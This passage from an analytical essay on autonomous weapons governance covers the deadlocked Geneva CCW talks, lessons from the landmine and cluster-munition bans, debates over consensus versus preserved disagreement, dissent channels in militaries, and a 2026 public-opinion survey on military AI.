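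Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and says that both got what they wanted. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats quoted by The Guardian, who accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said that the Americans had looked for a way to agree. One diplomat told Agence France-Presse that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, responded to such claims by saying that "nobody's innocent", and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia. This is plausible, since a government that dislikes a treaty has no reason to say so while another is already blocking it. Because of the consensus rule, it is impossible to tell how many would have objected if Russia had kept quiet.

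Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. She conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline that In den Bosch had already written off in March. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The physicist Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The quarrel over observers also kept the conference from reviewing how states are carrying out the convention's existing rules, which got less attention even though civilian casualties are rising.

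Nakamitsu and Tegmark are describing the same document, and its wording supports both of them. For the first time, the parties have told the GGE to produce an instrument instead of a set of elements for one. But the mandate lists no measures for keeping people in control, while the earlier text listed five. The drafters can still use the adopted report and the lines that delegates deleted from it, but restoring any of those lines will need the consent of the states that had it deleted. Any of the 128 parties can also object when the group makes its recommendation in 2028.

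## Whether governance should seek consensus or preserve disagreement

Reformers complain that there is too much dissent among states, since one government's objection can stop a treaty in Geneva. They also complain that there is too little dissent inside armies, where an officer's objection in an operations room often changes nothing. These complaints sound contradictory only because "consensus" has several meanings.

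For diplomats, consensus is the procedure that the CCW follows. It can also mean a shared understanding, so that "human control" would require the same of a Russian commander as of a Swiss one. Inside an armed force, it means that officers settle their doubts before they act. Consensus in one of these senses does not guarantee it in the others. All 128 parties to the CCW could accept a sentence about human control and still disagree about what it requires for each weapon. A hundred states could sign a treaty and read it in the same way while their armies punished anyone who delayed a strike.

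### Treaties without the main military powers

Universal agreement has the advantage of binding the states that have the weapons. Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Israel, Turkey and China are among the main makers and users of autonomous weapons. A ban signed only by states like Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would not stop the use of drones in Ukraine, and it might put its members at a disadvantage against an enemy who hadn't signed. Governments are also probably more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

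The case for agreeing on rules without the main powers is that they will accept only rules that change very little. Bower (2011), in *Authority in the Breach*, attributes this reasoning to the campaigners against landmines, who expected a strict treaty without important states to do more good than a weak one that everybody joined.

The bet depends on how a ban affects the states that reject it. Let m be the share of a weapon's use that the treaty's members account for, c the share of that use they give up, and x the share that non-members give up anyway. The treaty then reduces total use by

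m × c + (1 − m) × x

Suppose a weak treaty with universal membership reduces use by 20 percent, while a strict treaty ends all use by its members, who account for only 10 percent of the total. The strict treaty reduces use as much as the weak one if non-members cut their own use by about 11 percent, and more if they cut further.

Landmines are a good test because states wrote both kinds of treaty for the same weapon. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines by consensus. The protocol still allows antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, if armies fence and mark the minefield or use mines that destroy themselves. Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the CCW, and they finished the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. A decade later, governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over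 a wide area, also negotiated a separate treaty.

| Treaty | What it does | Parties | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mines protocol, 1996 version | Restricts antipersonnel mines | Just over 100 | All joined |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Bans antipersonnel mines | 162 | None joined |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Bans cluster munitions | 112 | None joined |

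Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined both bans, so the members include some serious military powers.

For about twenty years, the mine ban also seemed to restrain the states outside it. Landmine Monitor (2021), a yearly survey by campaigners for the ban, found that only Myanmar's government forces had newly used antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch (2021) attributed this restraint to the stigma the treaty had attached to the weapon. Non-members also kept fewer mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmine stockpiles and their destruction* (2019), the United States had reduced its stock from more than ten million to three million by 2014. China reported fewer than five million, but outsiders had long estimated 110 million, so some of the apparent drop may only correct a bad estimate.

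This restraint was easy to reverse. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*, the Obama administration limited American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, the Trump administration lifted the limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2024 the United States sent mines to Ukraine, breaking its 32-year moratorium on exports, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*.

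Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also driven members out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five governments cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine is still a member but has tried to suspend its obligations, and is making and using mines. Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are outside the treaty, have also used them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or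 injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

Stigma probably explains less of the earlier restraint than campaigners thought. Between 1999 and 2021, few non-members fought the kind of war in which armies lay long minefields. When India and Pakistan came close to one in 2001 and 2002, both mined their border. But the protocol that everyone could accept did no better in the hardest case, since Russia belongs to it and has mined large parts of Ukraine anyway.

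Monitors have not confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a party to the 2008 treaty. Five non-members (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) used them in the latest reporting period, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) lists 124 member countries, apparently including those that have signed but not ratified. The ban also affected at least one company in the United States, which never joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing the political climate as one reason.

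In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 countries refused, mostly because they feared it would legitimize newer models. So supporters of a ban have also used the consensus rule to block an agreement. Russia and the United States might have destroyed large old stocks under that protocol, but nobody can know whether this would have saved more lives than the stricter treaty has.

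Stigma would probably work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines. Anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is, but a drone that chose its own target looks much like one that a pilot steered, so a government can deny having used an autonomous one. Armies are also finding autonomous drones more useful as jamming spreads, whereas many had little need for mines when they gave them up. But a strict treaty doesn't prevent a weaker universal one, as the two mine treaties show, so governments that want a ban could write one among themselves and keep negotiating in Geneva.

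States could also take the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 a few days later. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. Adopting a treaty by vote doesn't guarantee that holdouts will join, but it gives them a treaty to join if they later change their minds.

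### Agreement on words and agreement on cases

Negotiators sometimes choose wording that each side can read in its own way, a technique called constructive ambiguity. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text had no "the" before "territories". Israel read the resolution as requiring withdrawal from some of the land, and Arab governments read it as requiring withdrawal from all of it.

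This vagueness was useful in the Sinai. Egypt and Israel both accepted the resolution as a starting point, and in 1979 signed a treaty that specified a complete withdrawal. Negotiators never settled the meaning for the West Bank. Israel built settlements under its own reading, and the two sides still quote the same sentence against each other. Vague wording does least harm when someone later settles its meaning and neither side can act in the meantime to make one reading hard to reverse.

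By that standard, a phrase like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is risky. The Geneva talks give states until 2028 to settle it, but armies will keep buying and using weapons under their own readings of it. If by 2028 governments have a hundred radar-hunting weapons in service that fly for nine hours without a communications link, they will be less willing to accept a reading that forbids them.

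In 1995, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more useful kind of partial agreement. People often agree about what to do in a particular case without agreeing why, which he called an *incompletely theorized agreement*. One person may want to protect an endangered bird because it has a right to live, and another because farmers need it to eat insects, but both can vote for the same law. Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on an abstract principle whose application remains in dispute. For example, most people accept that murder is wrong but still disagree about abortion.

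Agreement on human control has mostly been abstract, but people could also agree on specific cases for different reasons. For example, a campaigner, a military lawyer and a general may all support a rule that a drone must not learn new kinds of target during its flight. The campaigner may support it because a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill, the lawyer because the test results would no longer apply, and the general because the drone might learn to attack his own vehicles. None of them has to accept the others' reasons, or even the word "control".

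Agreement on specific cases isn't always easier to get. The UN draft of December 2025 contained much the same rule, but the final version did not. Everyone can see what governments would have to give up under a concrete rule, which is one reason diplomats fall back on abstract language. But even a failed attempt to agree on cases is useful because it shows which weapon each government wants to keep.

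The *Tallinn Manual*, on how international law applies to cyber operations, is a precedent for recording disagreement. The legal experts who wrote it, invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, agreed on the wording of each rule and noted in a commentary where they disagreed about its meaning. Governments could do the same for twenty hypothetical attacks, stating whether each would be lawful and whether a human had controlled it. The answers wouldn't bind anyone, but they would put on public record whether a state considered a six-hour hunt for targets over a city to be under human control.

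### Rules that form in practice

Armies develop norms for human control without waiting for diplomats to define it. Bode distinguishes legal norms, such as treaties and formal declarations, from social norms, the mostly unwritten understandings of what is acceptable. The reduced human role that Bode found in air defence is a social norm that nobody planned. It took shape over decades as engineers and officers solved immediate problems.

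Loitering munitions are a recent example. Bode found them in service with at least 15 militaries. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away. Manufacturers mostly describe them as having a human in or on the loop, but many seem able to attack without one. An army that owns such a weapon can stop requiring human approval overnight, perhaps because the enemy has started jamming its communications, without announcing a change of policy.

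This is why Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, objects to treating the problem as one for the future. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* adds that the working standards that emerge this way often contradict the principles states profess. Much of this process happens during design. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode points to choices that are hard to change once a system is in use, such as whether an operator can question the software's output.

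Practice doesn't automatically replace the stated rule, though. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by citing an exception confirms the rule. The Israeli military says that analysts examine each target independently, and the maker of the Kargu-2 says that an operator carries out its missions. Neither has argued that human control is unnecessary. Their statements suggest that the norm still has some force, since they would have no reason to make them if nobody expected human control.

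But a norm can come to require less even if its wording stays the same. If a government counts 20 seconds as an independent examination, it can defend both the norm and its 20-second reviews. Bode therefore recommends that states specify what the human is supposed to do. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time and an independent source of information, while someone who is there to be accountable may only need to sign. Each government could state which purpose its operators serve, and others could then check whether its arrangements fit that purpose. Governments wouldn't need to agree on one purpose for every weapon.

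States that dislike a practice also have to object openly, because in international law silence can count as acceptance when a government would have been expected to respond. In September 2026 Turkey put on record its view that the UN text creates no new standards, and nobody replied. A two-sentence reply from Austria or Brazil would have taken little effort and preserved the disagreement for later negotiators.

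### Deliberation and agonism

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether politics should aim for agreement. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a decision is legitimate if everyone it affects could accept it after a free discussion in which people yield to better arguments, not to rank or threats. Real discussions fall short of this ideal, but critics can measure them against it.

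Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, adds a practical reason to include many kinds of people. Nobody knows in advance who will have the useful idea, so a group whose members think differently may do better than a group of similar experts. Differences among reviewers can also reduce errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same wrong target only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same outdated database and miss the same targets, the figure stays at 20 percent. Repeated staff reviews of the school building in Minab didn't help.

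The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that discussion can resolve the deepest conflicts. People disagree about power partly because they have different interests and loyalties, so Mouffe thinks every consensus reflects who was stronger at the time and excludes somebody. Her alternative to antagonism, in which opponents see each other as enemies to destroy, is agonism, in which they see each other as legitimate adversaries and keep contesting decisions under common rules. Mouffe warns that conflicts without a legitimate outlet tend to return in a worse form.

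Mouffe's suspicion of consensus plausibly applies to the phrase "responsible military AI". Most governments can endorse it, but the discussion then starts from the assumption that armies will use AI and only need to use it well. In a post for the ICRC's law blog, the political theorist Elke Schwarz gives several reasons to question that assumption.

Schwarz's most practical reason is that the software keeps changing. Drones reportedly need updates every six to twelve weeks to remain effective, and each substantial update can break something that worked before. A drone would go through 9 to 17 versions in the two years diplomats have given themselves, so rules written in response to the latest version will always come too late.

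Venture capitalists have put about $130 billion into military technology startups since 2021. Most startups fail, so investors need a few enormous successes. They therefore favour quick contracts and bold promises, and they spend heavily on lobbying. Schwarz also argues that AI tends to spread because it works better with more data and more connected systems. Staff who have a tool for finding targets look for new uses for it instead of asking whether to use it at all. In time they may use it to find people who merely look suspicious.

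The claim about spreading is the hardest to test, and armies do sometimes drop tools that disappoint them, but the other reasons don't depend on it. Schwarz concludes that governments should work out when not to use AI. This is a concrete way to preserve disagreement, because every proposal to buy a system would have to include a serious case for doing without it, which official reviews rarely require.

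### Contestation inside an army

One proposal, the "democratic offset", applies agonism to military AI. The name alludes to the Pentagon's earlier "offset" strategies, which tried to balance rivals' advantages with better technology. The democratic offset is supposed to gain its advantage from openness. Its argument is that human control depends on the surrounding society, since soldiers who could never contradict anyone in peacetime are unlikely to start in war. If so, a treaty that requires a human in the loop would protect civilians less from a dictatorship's army than from a democracy's.

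Supporters want "loops of contestation" in which software can flag problems with orders, soldiers can question both the orders and the software, and civil society can question all of it as far as secrecy permits. They borrow the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's method of agonistic machine learning, which requires developers to provide at least one other way of modelling the same event, so that nobody mistakes one model's interpretation for the only possible one. In the example of the truck under the trees, one model might classify the truck as an ammunition carrier because of its route, while another, built on information about local trade, might classify it as a flour delivery because it is market day.

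Disagreement between models could help an overworked unit decide where to spend its time. Suppose one model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a second model disputes 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones.

| | Files | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Not disputed | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Spending ten minutes on each disputed file takes 25 hours and concentrates the effort where errors are most common. However, officers may approve the other 850 files with little scrutiny, and those still contain 40 wrong targets. The method also fails if both models learned from the same data, because they would make the same mistakes.

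The proposal depends on a stronger contrast between democracies and dictatorships than exists. Stanislav Petrov was a Soviet officer when he rejected a computer's warning, and the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target served in a democracy's army. One argument for open societies' advantage was that a country with censorship could not produce anything like ChatGPT, but Chinese companies have since produced several such systems. Freedom to object in civilian life probably helps, though armies in democracies are still hierarchies. The proposal itself calls for experiments to test its claims.

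An army also can't leave a strike undecided because its officers disagree, but it can preserve their objections after it decides. The US State Department has done something similar since 1971, when it created the Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use the channel to send objections to senior officials, who are supposed to answer them, and the rules forbid reprisals. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge air strikes against the Syrian government, but the administration did not change its policy. As that case shows, dissenters don't always want less force, so an army that protects objections will also have to protect those of officers who think a cancelled strike should have gone ahead.

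Earlier experiments on dissent suggest that sincere objections are more useful than assigned ones, so in targeting the aim would be to keep sincere objectors willing to speak. An officer whose doubt about the truck proved wrong should feel able to raise another the next day. That is easier when a decision can be made without everyone agreeing, because nobody has to concede the argument before the next request arrives.

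### From the operator to the decision to go to war

Even the best-designed operations room doesn't settle whether the war should be happening. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told a CCW meeting in 2016 that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. *Il/legal War* (Suchman 2025), a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis, takes up the question of the war itself and extends meaningful human control from the people who operate weapons to the citizens in whose name a government fights.

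Suchman's main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw a message in which its American counterpart asked for help spying on UN delegates, to gain information that would help the US win a Security Council vote for war. Gun leaked the message to a newspaper, confessed to spare colleagues from interrogation, and was charged under the Official Secrets Act. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2004 after Gun's lawyer threatened to use it to examine the legality of the war. The invasion had gone ahead despite huge protests around the world.

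Even if operators had controlled every weapon perfectly during the invasion of Iraq, the public would still have had little say over a war that officials justified with false evidence about its weapons. Suchman asks whether human control might include refusing to use a weapon at all in an illegal war, and calls for institutions that can hold governments accountable for starting wars as well as for how they fight them.

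It is harder to say what those institutions would have done in 2003. The US Congress authorised the war and the House of Commons voted for it, so elected bodies did exercise control, though on bad information. The evidence came from secret services, and more democracy at the top would not have been enough without more honest evidence, which Gun tried to supply with her leak.

Lawyers also have a reason to keep the two subjects apart. The laws of war apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. If soldiers in an illegal war could never fight lawfully, they would have less reason to spare prisoners or check targets. Ukrainian and Russian drone operators should have the same duty to look for civilians, even though Ukraine is defending itself. So Suchman's wider question is better treated as an addition to rules for operators than as a replacement.

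### What the public accepts

If citizens should have more say, their views matter. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

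The defence system got the lowest score in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People were more willing to accept software that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack, and still more willing to accept uses that kill nobody. The public therefore seems to make roughly the same distinction as many diplomats, though fairly weakly.

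Opinions about AI in general best predicted support for its military use. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive, and people who accept military force were also more supportive, but to a lesser degree. Agreement with statements such as "machines should never decide about life and death without human control" was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, though it was linked to lower support for the defence system. Unexpectedly, people who worried more about the risks of AI were slightly more in favour of armies using it. Perhaps they think that something so dangerous can't be left to the enemy, but the survey can't establish this.

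Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and differences among people within each country accounted for the rest. This makes it hard to explain the dispute in Geneva as a clash of national values. A Chinese and a German respondent picked at random would differ for mostly the same reasons as two Germans. A government also can't assume its position expresses a national consensus, because there probably isn't one.

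The survey has important limitations. It did not cover Russia, Ukraine, Israel or Turkey, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of the industry that makes them. Respondents in China may have answered cautiously. The scenario in which the machine acts alone described a defence system, which sounds more acceptable than a drone searching a city. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have faced more principled opposition.

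The survey had no question about how much a human should do before approving a target suggested by software. Respondents who accepted such software may have imagined an officer who checks each target carefully. Politicians could satisfy the public's apparent wish for human involvement with an officer who clicks "approve" after half a minute, and the survey doesn't show whether people would still accept the software if they saw how that officer worked.

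### Who gains when nobody agrees

Preserving disagreement hurts some states more than others. International law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids, so without an agreement on autonomous weapons, only the existing laws of war restrain armies' use of them. States that already use the weapons can keep doing so while the debate continues, but governments that want a ban gain nothing from the delay. Ministers who want to avoid a decision can also use the openness of the debate to justify prolonging it.

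In an operations room, unresolved disagreement can have the opposite effect. If a strike lapses when nobody answers an officer's objection, the disagreement protects the people targeted. The value of keeping a dispute open therefore depends on what happens in the meantime. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model would apply the same default in international law, prohibiting most autonomous attacks until states agree on an exception. A temporary ban on the most dangerous weapons during negotiations would have a similar effect. Either measure would put the states that now benefit from delay at a disadvantage while talks continue, so they are unlikely to accept it.

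Agonism also needs some prior agreement. Mouffe's adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what it means. Russia and Ukraine are at war and share no such commitment, but both have ratified the Geneva Conventions. The ban on attacking people who have surrendered has to hold before anyone can argue about 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and reopening it for the sake of debate would only help armies that want to escape it.

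Treaties can combine fixed rules with continuing dispute. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, has universal membership. To tighten limits on substances it already covers, members first seek consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide for everyone. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fix a few prohibitions in its text and leave details such as maximum flight times to a similar vote. Outvoted governments could explain their objections on the record and try again at the next meeting.

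Few military powers would give other states that much say over their weapons today. Refrigerants were different because industry could sell substitutes, and no army feared losing a war without the old chemicals. But states that are ready for a strict treaty could adopt the voting rule among themselves, so that one member with a promising new drone couldn't stop the rest from updating the limits.
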